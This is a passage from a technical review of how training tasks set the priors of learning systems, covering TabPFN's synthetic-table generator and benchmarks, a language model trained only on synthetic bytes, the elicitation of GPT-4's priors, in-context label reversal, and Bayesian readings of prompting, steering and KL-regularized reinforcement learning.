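2. It builds a random graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
3. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories.
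4. For each row, it feeds random noise into the variables that have no causes and calculates the others from them, adding more noise at every arrow.
5. It picks some variables at random as the visible columns and another as the one to predict.
6. It makes the table messier by distorting scales, rounding numbers into buckets and deleting values.

The variables the generator leaves out act as hidden causes. Because the generator picks the columns at random, a column may be a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither. Some graphs consist of separate pieces, so some columns are unrelated to the target. The network learns to handle irrelevant columns and missing values because its training tables contain them, without anyone writing a rule for either.

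Each TabPFN model trained on about 130 million such tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. The model's forecasts are only approximately Bayesian, since they fail the martingale test, but they can still be accurate.

### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. In classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best tree-based alternative. With up to four hours of tuning for both, TabPFN scored 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822. AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many methods, scored 0.914 in four hours, while TabPFN with default settings took 2.8 seconds.

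The rescaling can make small differences look large. If every method scores between 0.90 and 0.91 on a dataset, a raw difference of 0.001 becomes 0.1. CatBoost also won on some datasets, and the researchers recommend tree-based methods for larger tables and for regression on very jagged functions.

None of these comparisons isolates the prior, because TabPFN differs from the other methods in almost every respect. A small fine-tuning experiment isolates it better, since only the training tasks changed and the architecture stayed the same. The researchers trained TabPFN further on one set of sine curves and tested it on another. Its predictions improved, and the gain was larger when the two sets were more alike.

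Prior Labs, where several of the researchers work, has since extended both the network and its prior. According to the company's *TabPFN-3* (2026), the version released in May 2026 handles up to a million rows and was trained on more than eight trillion synthetic tokens. Its generator added tables with spatial structure, tables with rows in time order, and tasks that require extrapolation. TabPFN-2.5 had struggled with rapid oscillations, so the company improved the generator's wave functions, and TabPFN-3 handles such oscillations well. The architecture also changed, so the prior may not account for all of the improvement.

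Synthetic tables have also compared well with real ones as training data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes Real-TabPFN as a variant of TabPFN with further training on real tables. TabPFN-3, trained only on synthetic tables, beat a tuned ensemble of a later version of Real-TabPFN by 72 Elo points on the TabArena benchmark, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of comparisons. The two models again differ in more than their training data.

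The current version of TabPFN, 3.5, dates from September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on seven benchmarks, including first of 89 methods on TabArena. On four of the seven, the top-ranked model was a proprietary version that does extra computation for each prediction. Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists new features for November but no newer model, and *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), also from November, uses 3 and 3.5 as the two latest versions.

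TabPFN-3.5 is weaker where the test rows differ systematically from the labelled ones. The BeyondArena benchmark includes tables where the test rows come from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. On these tables, and on very large ones, ensembles of carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best. TabPFN-3.5 matches these ensembles on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

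Results on medical data are also mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on four of eight medical datasets but clearly lower on the two intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also reports no overall advantage for the foundation models.

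### Whether the network keeps learning as data grow

Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN on tables of at most 2,048 rows but tested it on tables with up to 10,000. The Bayesian argument doesn't cover the larger tables, because the network was never trained on inputs of that size. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), Thomas Nagler examines this problem without Bayesian ideas, treating the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a dataset into a forecast.

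The error of such a formula consists of variance, which depends on which rows happened to be in the sample, and bias, which remains after averaging over many samples. Nagler shows that the variance disappears if each row's influence shrinks as the table grows. The bias disappears only if the forecast comes to depend mainly on rows similar to the one being predicted. The transformers used for PFNs at the time guaranteed the shrinking influence but not the focus on similar rows.

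A simplified attention layer shows why. Suppose it averages the labels of all rows, with weights proportional to exp(s), where the similarity score s lies between −2 and 2. No row can then have more than e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of another. In a table of 10,000 rows, each row has at most about 0.5% of the total weight, so the forecast is stable, and adding rows makes it more so. But if 90% of the rows are unlike the row being predicted, together they keep at least 14% of the weight however large the table becomes, so extra data don't remove the forecast's bias.

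Real PFNs have many layers and can do better than this, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. TabPFN-3 rescales its attention according to the number of rows, which lets the weights concentrate as a table grows. Prior Labs adopted the rescaling to improve performance on large training sets, and it is the kind of change that Nagler's analysis implies is needed.

*Universal priors* reports experiments in which a transformer given longer inputs than those it was trained on behaved like a Bayesian reasoner who raises the likelihood to some power α before applying Bayes' rule. If α were one half, two observations would count as one. Such a learner still improves with more data, but more slowly than it should.

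### A language model trained without language

*Learning to Learn a Language*, by Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, applies the same approach to text. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), released in October 2026, has about 300 million parameters. It trained on 150 billion synthetic bytes and no real text.

Every training sequence comes from a new artificial "language", a system of 8 to 32 variables. At each step, a variable gets its new value from a few of the others through a random equation with a little noise. The generator rounds eight variables to 0 or 1, and these eight bits form the next byte. The remaining variables are hidden and serve as the system's memory. Some variables change only every 2, 4 or up to 64 steps, which creates longer-range patterns.

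The noise gives every sequence of bytes a positive probability under this prior, so the ideal forecast is defined even for English. But an English article is so improbable under the prior that having a defined forecast guarantees little in practice.

PFLM nevertheless learned to predict real text from its context. A predictor with no information needs 8 bits for each byte. After a million bytes of Wikipedia, PFLM needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language (English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese or Korean). These figures are hard to compare across languages because the encoding uses one byte for an English letter but three for a Chinese character.

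Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also compared PFLM with standard compressors on six other kinds of data. A bigram model predicts each byte from the one before it, gzip looks for repeated strings, and PPMd predicts from the last several bytes. The table gives the average number of bits per byte, so lower is better:

| Data | PFLM | PPMd | gzip | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
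| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Piano music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |

PFLM had the best result in every row, though on DNA it hardly improved on the 2 bits per letter needed to encode four equally likely letters. The comparison has no compressor results for Wikipedia, so it isn't known whether PFLM would also beat the compressors on natural language.

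Neither PFLM nor any of these compressors starts with any information about molecules or music, so PFLM's wins suggest that training on the artificial languages gave it a useful general bias. The wins don't show which features of the generator matter. Testing that would require training the same transformer on simpler artificial data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared their generator with simpler ones, such as random Markov chains, but only by the statistics of the output. Only their generator resembled natural text on all four of their basic measures. Without the slow variables, its long-range dependence fell by 18%.

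The model predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens. When counting upwards, it took longer to learn the steps where a digit carries over, such as 199 to 200. After 8,192 examples, it could identify the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time if one was half the other, but only 68% of the time if their ratio was 14 to 15. It learned to predict which numbers are prime better than a forecast based only on how common primes are (0.28 bits per number compared with 0.37). It learned nothing about the binary digits of π, and its loss was still one bit per digit after a million digits.

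### Priors over programs and formal languages

A short computer program can produce the digits of π, so a prior over programs would give them a much higher probability than PFLM did. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s. It essentially gives a program of L bits a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. By the earlier bound on rare tasks, the total loss on a sequence that an L-bit program produces is at most about L bits. If a program for π took 1,000 bits, the predictor would lose at most about 1,000 bits over the whole infinite sequence, whereas PFLM lost about a million bits on the first million digits.

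No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictor exactly, so Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate it in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They ran random programs on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, and trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the programs' output. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained this way could also predict sequences from narrower generators.

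This transfer is the best evidence that the networks learned something general from the programs. Isolating the effect of the prior would also require training the same transformers on narrower data and testing them on the same sequences. Even with perfectly chosen training data, a network would fall far short of Solomonoff's predictor, because it does a limited amount of computation per step and so can't imitate programs that run for a long time between outputs.

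McCoy and Griffiths (2025) chose a much narrower prior, which covers only formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). They meta-learned an LSTM's starting weights from these languages, then trained it on real English in the ordinary way. Its weights therefore changed as it learned English, whereas PFLM's stayed fixed.

This study has the cleanest comparison of the group. It compares LSTMs with the same architecture and training data but either meta-learned or random starting weights, so any difference in performance must come from the meta-training. The meta-learned weights helped a great deal with formal languages when examples were scarce, but only a little with English. One reason may be that the English corpus was much larger, and starting weights matter less as ordinary training goes on.

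### A prior that the user can change

Each of these networks has a single prior, and changing it requires more training. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) puts the prior into the input instead. The user supplies several complete datasets from related tasks before the dataset of interest.

Suppose the input begins with long series of flips from twenty coins, half of which land heads about 20% of the time and the other half about 80%. A new coin then gives three heads in four flips. The learner should infer that coins from this source have biases of roughly 0.2 or 0.8, and forecast a probability of heads close to 0.765 for the next flip. It should not pool all the flips as if they came from one coin, which would give a forecast of about 0.5.

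In general, the related datasets D₁ to D_K provide evidence about an unknown setting λ of the prior, such as its average. The ideal forecast is

P(next | data, D₁, …, D_K) = ∫ P(next | data, λ) × P(λ | data, D₁, …, D_K) dλ.

To train a network to do this, Zhu and colleagues draw a value of λ for each training sequence, draw several tasks from the resulting prior, and score the network only on the last task.

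They also trained networks without the related datasets, which isolates the effect of supplying a prior. In one experiment, each task had eight coefficients that determined the probability of a yes or no answer, and the priors differed in the average coefficient. The table shows the KL divergence from the correct forecast, multiplied by 1,000, after 20 examples of the new task. The last column is for an MCMC method that received the same related datasets and knew the form of the prior:

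| Average coefficient | Network with related datasets | Network without them | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 37.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 (outside the training range) | 3.7 | 62.7 | 5.6 |

The related datasets helped most when the prior was far from the centre of the training range. In a separate test, the network's forecasts were much closer to the correct ones than to those of a method that pools all the data. The network was thus using the related datasets as a prior rather than as extra observations of the new task.

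The method relies on conditions being similar to those in training. One network was trained on inputs with at most ten related datasets. Its divergence from the correct forecast was 0.0014 with ten datasets and 0.029 with fifteen, even though the extra datasets contained useful information. Zhu and colleagues think the main cause is that the input was longer than any in training.

They also tested the method on real air temperatures in Central Europe, where the related datasets covered the same area at other times. When the training data came from all of 2019, adding two related datasets lowered the log loss on new 2019 data from −2.02 to −2.33. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) The improvement on data from 2020 was just as large.

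But when the training data came only from the first half of the year, adding the related datasets raised the log loss on the second half from −0.39 to 7.13 and the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. The related datasets still clearly helped on data from late June, just after the training period, so a check on those data would have favoured the model that later failed.

With an adjustable prior, the designer no longer has to pick a single prior but must still decide which priors to include in training and how often each appears. This choice is again fixed in the weights.

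### Tuning the generator on real data

One objection to the success of designed priors is that their designers adjusted them on real data. Hollmann and colleagues tried many random settings of TabPFN's generator and kept those that worked best on real development datasets. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings for PFLM's training data by how well the model transferred to natural language, so real text influenced PFLM's prior even though the model never trained on it.

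Using real data to choose the best of 1,000 generator settings passes on at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of information about that data. That is far too little to store even one small table, so a network can't have memorised real datasets through such a choice. Most of its ability must come from the structure of the generator and from training. But 10 bits may be enough to move a method ahead of close rivals on a benchmark. Designers also look at failures and write new parts of the generator, which can pass on much more information.

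Hollmann and colleagues kept their development datasets separate from the test datasets. For one of TabPFN-3's evaluations, Prior Labs left out 26 of 300 datasets because developers had used them for earlier models. These precautions prevent tuning to the test tables, but the generator may still suit the kinds of table in published benchmarks better than those in, say, an intensive-care unit.

The objection applies more strongly to later versions. BeyondArena had shown that earlier models did badly on grouped data, on tables with many columns, and on columns with many categories. Prior Labs then changed TabPFN-3.5's generator to produce more realistic examples of all three, and reported the improvement on BeyondArena. The benchmark and the TabPFN-3 report share four authors. Fixing known weaknesses is sensible, but BeyondArena can no longer show how well the prior works on problems that the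 prior's designers had not anticipated.

The objection is weaker against the idea that training tasks set the prior. Tuning a generator can improve results on real tables only if changing the artificial tasks changes how the network learns from real ones. It is still doubtful that an engineer can write a good prior from general knowledge, without repeatedly checking it against real data. A fair test would fix the generator before collecting datasets from fields that played no part in its design.

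## The prior of a large language model and what changes it

Since nobody can write down the task distribution of web text, researchers have to infer a language model's prior from its answers. Those answers also depend on how the model turns its probabilities into a reply. A model that gives heads a 60% chance may answer "heads" 60% of the time or every time, and a method that assumes the wrong rule can infer a prior the model doesn't have.

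### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Psychologists elicit people's priors with a method called iterated learning. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it to GPT-4. To find the model's prior over men's lifespans, they repeated two steps:

1. Give the model a man's current age and ask how long he will live.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and return to the first step.

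The method assumes that the model answers by sampling from its posterior. If a lifespan h is drawn from the model's prior and an age d from the likelihood, the pair has probability P(h) × P(d | h). Replacing h with a new draw from P(h | d) leaves that joint distribution unchanged, so the new lifespan also follows the prior. Chains that start from a different distribution gradually approach the prior.

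Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. The chains for lifespans settled after about two rounds, and those for the box-office takings of films after about eleven. For all six everyday quantities, the most common values matched those from human participants. The full distributions differed most for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

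If a model really has the prior elicited from it, that prior should also predict the model's answers to other questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this by asking GPT-4 how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Bayesian predictions from the elicited prior matched GPT-4's answers only a little better than predictions from a uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes on, the correlations with GPT-4's answers were 0.86 for the elicited prior and 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the elicited prior had a slightly larger average error.

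The strangest result was that GPT-4's predictions for coin flips gathered near all heads or all tails, as if most coins had two heads or two tails. In each round, GPT-4 received the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and that prediction set the coin's bias for the next round.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model with no prior could produce this pattern. Suppose the model always predicts the share of heads it has observed, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next 10 flips come from a coin with bias 0.7. The number of heads changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Since the expected number of heads stays the same in every round, 70% of chains that start with 7 heads end at all heads and 30% at all tails.

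The test varies the starting count, because chains that sample from a posterior eventually stop depending on where they began. GPT-4o-mini failed, and its results depended on the starting count almost exactly as simple repetition predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, with priors centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start, because it avoids predicting zero heads, which leaves all heads as the only count where a chain can get stuck. On lifespans, each model reached much the same distribution from every start.

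Cui and Yu did not retest the original GPT-4, so its U-shaped coin prior is doubtful but not refuted. The lifespan prior is much more credible.

### The bias towards heads

Researchers can read an open model's next-word probabilities directly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and found that every model they tested favoured heads over tails.

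Base models, which have had only pretraining, generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated for the coin. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0 or 100%. Size hardly mattered among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

This preference may reflect word frequency more than anything about coins, since a base model predicts text and people may write "heads" more often than "tails". Gupta and colleagues note that some models have no single token for "tails" and build it from two, which suggests that the word is rarer in their training data.

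Examples improved the forecasts more than statements did. Three flips in the prompt helped considerably, although even 100 did not fully correct the forecasts. To study how the models update, Gupta and colleagues gave them 50 flips from a coin with bias 0.75, then 50 from one with bias 0.25. A Bayesian rule that gives older flips less weight fitted the forecasts well, in some cases almost perfectly. The rule multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip.

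If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If it is smaller, all the past flips together never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) flips. The table shows the best-fitting values and this limit for three pairs of models:

| Model | γ, base | Limit (flips) | γ, instruction-tuned | Limit (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
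| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating. That would be fair if γ were close to 1, but a learner with a limit of two flips can't estimate a fixed bias precisely, whatever its prior. Fast forgetting suits a coin whose bias keeps changing, as it did in this test. They also suggest that instruction tuning shortens the memory, but it lengthened Mistral's.

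*BayesBench* (2026) repeated the exercise with 100 flips, one per turn, and compared each forecast with the exact one under a uniform prior. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. Smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' forecasts often went close to 0 or 1, even though the true biases were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But the prompt asked the model to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. An extreme probability may therefore reflect how the model answers rather than what it has inferred about the coin.

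### When the right answer is unlikely text

A prior over text can also affect tasks that don't involve probability. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that training on next-word prediction should make models better at producing probable text, even in tasks with one correct answer. In their experiments, models reversed a list of words more accurately when the result was a likely sequence of words.

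Decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, shows how this could happen. The coded message determines the answer, so a prior wouldn't change the output of an exact decoder. But suppose a model decodes imprecisely, and its calculation favours the right word over a similar one by only 20 to 1. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in that context, the posterior odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word.

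The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to produce more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

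o1-preview had less trouble with rare tasks than with rare answers. Earlier models had done much worse on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview scored 99.9% on that version and 100% on the usual one, though the unusual one took far more reasoning tokens. A gap in accuracy reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was much better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

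o1-preview dates from September 2024 and is far behind current models, so its accuracies are now history. The acronym result suggests that the effect can survive as extra work after accuracy has reached its ceiling.

### Which rule a model infers from ambiguous examples

A few examples usually fit several rules, and the rule a model follows shows its inductive bias. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measures this bias with prompts that fit two rules. For example, a prompt might label positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review then shows which rule the model follows, because it would be labelled 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic.

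Si and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, using 16 examples per prompt. Both relied much more on sentiment than on alternatives such as topic, length and punctuation. But on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning.

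The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. The table shows how often the models followed it, averaged over tasks:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation with each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

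A learner that treated every label as correct would need only one example of the last kind to discard the wrong rule. With such examples, text-davinci-002's predictions still matched the intended rule only about half the time. These interventions were least effective when the model was already strongly biased toward the other feature.

### How many examples it takes to reverse a label

Reversed labels put the examples in direct conflict with the prior. In the main experiment of *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023), models received 16 examples per class with the labels swapped, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that adopts the reversal should score well below 50%. The score of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores barely changed, and the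 researchers concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the part about small models. They measured probabilities as well as accuracy, and found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters could partly learn reversed labels, but their confidence levelled off well below what they reached with ordinary labels. Results for arbitrary labels such as A and B fell between those for ordinary and reversed labels. The models learned arbitrary labels faster than reversed ones, and about equally well whichever label was assigned to which class.

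This levelling-off is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. If the reversed rule has any prior probability, consistent examples should keep raising its odds. A learner that discounted older examples but kept its full prior would level off, and Kossen and colleagues found that examples near the end of the prompt counted for more.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation for the effect of model size. Small models rely mainly on the most important features, while larger ones cover more features and so are more affected by noise in the examples.

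Newer experiments give conflicting results on whether small models can learn reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn them on tasks that depend on the context. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot. However, his main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

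His raw figures are more informative. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was wrong on about 10% of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. After eight examples with reversed labels, it gave the reversed label on 52.6%. The examples had a large effect, but did not make the model reverse its answers reliably.

The number of examples may explain much of the disagreement. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log odds of a new behaviour after N examples as

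log prior odds + c × N^(1−α),

where c measures the strength of the evidence and α makes each further example count for less. The formula resembles the one for memorisation during training, with examples in place of training steps. If c is 1 and α is 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 take about 48 examples to overcome, and odds of 1 to 1,000,000 take about 191. Squaring the odds quadruples the number of examples.

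The researchers fitted this model to five sets of questions in which the examples gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct an unusual persona, such as one that finds life meaningless. On held-out data, the fitted model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities. Llama also learned reversed sentiment labels for financial news, but needed many more examples.

### What a prompt can reach

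An ideal predictor can use a prompt only as evidence. It multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the prompt, and this update cannot produce some target distributions. Genewein and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on prompt tuning, prove that a long enough prompt can reach any single task to which pretraining gave positive probability. A mixture of tasks may be unreachable, however long the prompt is.

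Suppose a predictor has learned a uniform prior over coin biases, and we want a prompt that makes its forecasts match a target: a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance. The first forecast of heads must be 0.5, so the prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails. If the next flip is heads, the forecast should then be 0.68. The predictor's forecast is 0.667 with an empty prompt, 0.6 if the prompt contains one head and one tail, and 0.538 if it contains five of each. Longer balanced prompts make the match worse because they are evidence for a fair coin, which the target excludes.

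Genewein and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and an LSTM. They tried all 64 prompts of six flips, as well as soft prompts, which are vectors chosen by gradient descent that need not correspond to any token. For a single coin with bias 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the optimum, but no sequence of six flips did. For the two-coin mixture, none of the prompts reached the optimum, not even soft prompts of 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum in both networks.

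Soft prompts can also do more than supply evidence. A soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict coin flips almost optimally, although the network had no learned prior to condition on. The Bayesian limits therefore don't strictly apply to soft prompts, even though the results of the two-coin experiment were consistent with those limits.

These limits are harder to interpret for a language model. A prompt can describe the two coins in words, and if the training text contained similar descriptions, the mixture may count as a single task. But the base models in the coin study largely ignored a stated bias, so a description may not help.

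Activation steering also changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It adds a vector to the activations, usually the difference between their averages on two contrasting sets of prompts. In experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, steering acted like a change in the prior. It shifted the log odds in proportion to the strength of the vector, which added to the effect of the examples. In the earlier calculation, steering that raised the prior odds from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32 would reduce the number of examples needed from 48 to 12.

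### How rewards reweight the model

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. For each prompt x, the objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the new model's distribution over answers, π_ref is the reference model's and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* derives the optimum:

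π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp[r(y | x)/β] / Z(x).

Here r is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), so it is largest when π = π*. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1. The optimum multiplies the odds on B by exp(1/β):

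| β | Odds on B multiplied by | Final probability of B, starting from 10% | Final probability of B, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.27% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 96% |

A weak enough penalty can therefore overturn any preference of the reference model, unless B starts with a probability of exactly zero. In practice, very rare answers are also a problem, because training has to sample an answer before it can reward it. Real algorithms only approximate this optimum. In experiments on Qwen3 models, training methods closely related in theory made nearly identical updates when the reference model covered the good answers well, but diverged when it covered them poorly.

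The formula also suggests why large models might be overconfident about coins. Suppose a reference model correctly gives heads a probability of 0.75, and training rewards each correct guess with 1. The expected rewards for heads and tails are 0.75 and 0.25. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds on heads by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the probability of heads to 99.8%. The model would still have inferred the coin's bias correctly, but its output probabilities would no longer match it.

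### What pretraining still controls

Pretraining influences some of a model's final biases more than others, but it doesn't settle them. At the optimum, if two answers earn the same reward, their exponential factors cancel and the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model, so preferences that don't affect the reward remain. Preferences that lower the reward can remain in part if the penalty is strong or training stops early. That may be why o1-preview still had trouble with improbable answers after reinforcement learning.

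The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. The formula also describes a prior over answers, not over tasks, so it doesn't directly predict how a model will learn from new examples.

Wei and colleagues measured such a change by comparing Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the versions instruction-tuned on example answers rather than with rewards. With the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the corresponding PaLM. When the labels in the examples were reversed, accuracy measured against the original labels fell as low as 31% for PaLM, but no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below 50%. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but less likely to abandon the usual meanings of old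 ones. A complete description of the pretraining data would therefore not have been enough to predict how the tuned models respond to examples.

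## Whether large language models update consistently on evidence

A language model's answers can reveal its prior only if it has a single, stable one. If it does, its forecasts must be consistent with one another in certain ways, whatever that prior is. Consistency can therefore be tested even in a model trained on web text, whose training prior is unknown.

### What a single prior requires

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.60, samples a flip from that forecast and adds the result to its input. Its forecast then rises to 0.70 if the sample was heads and falls to 0.50 if it was tails, so the average new forecast is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. The martingale property requires this average to stay at 0.60, because a flip generated by the model contains no information about the coin. The average would have been exactly 0.60 if the forecast had fallen to 0.45 after tails.

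A prior over coins also makes the order of flips irrelevant, because every coin gives heads-tails and tails-heads the same probability. The martingale property is weaker, and a learner can satisfy it even when order affects its forecasts. For example, a learner might always move its forecast of heads a fifth of the way towards the latest flip. From 0.60, it moves to 0.68 after heads and 0.48 after tails. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, these average 0.60, and at every later step the average likewise equals the current forecast. But the learner forecasts 0.544 after heads-tails and 0.584 after tails-heads, and no prior over coins could produce both. A model that fails the martingale test therefore has no such prior, but a model can also pass without having one.

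Failing both tests doesn't prove that a model breaks Bayes' rule, though. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to heads and tails alternating fails them, yet it follows Bayes' rule given that assumption. The tests apply only if the model treats the data as exchangeable. A language model may not, since a string of zeros and ones in its training text could have come from almost any source.

### The case against a Bayesian reading

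Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a hypothetical drug trial to explain why drift would matter in practice. Halfway through a trial with 100 patients, a drug company asks a language model to generate outcomes for the other 50. It repeats this many times and uses the average result to decide whether to continue. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the drift affects the decision. If order matters, the decision also depends on which patient the model fills in first.

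They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained coin flips, numbers from a normal distribution, or short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Each model continued the sequence many times. They checked whether values late in the continuations had the same average as early ones, and whether the relation between two values stayed the same however far apart they were. They counted a violation when a result fell outside the range that a Bayesian reference model produced under the same procedure.

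Most models passed with 50 coin flips in the prompt and continuations of 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4, on coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations became more frequent with continuations of 100 flips. In the main experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

A further test checked whether uncertainty falls at the Bayesian rate as a prompt gets longer. The biases estimated from different continuations should cluster more tightly, and their spread should halve each time the amount of data quadruples. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few coin flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

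Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. The failures on short continuations are the best evidence for this. Long continuations are a harsher test, because a model has more chances to switch to another kind of text. A model with a 1% chance of switching at each step will have switched in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers kept most continuations short for this reason.

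The alternating predictor shows that their claim that a model with these violations follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning is too strong. But for these models and prompts, they did rule out a single prior over independent draws from a fixed source, which is the kind of prior most theories of in-context learning assume.

### What order dependence costs

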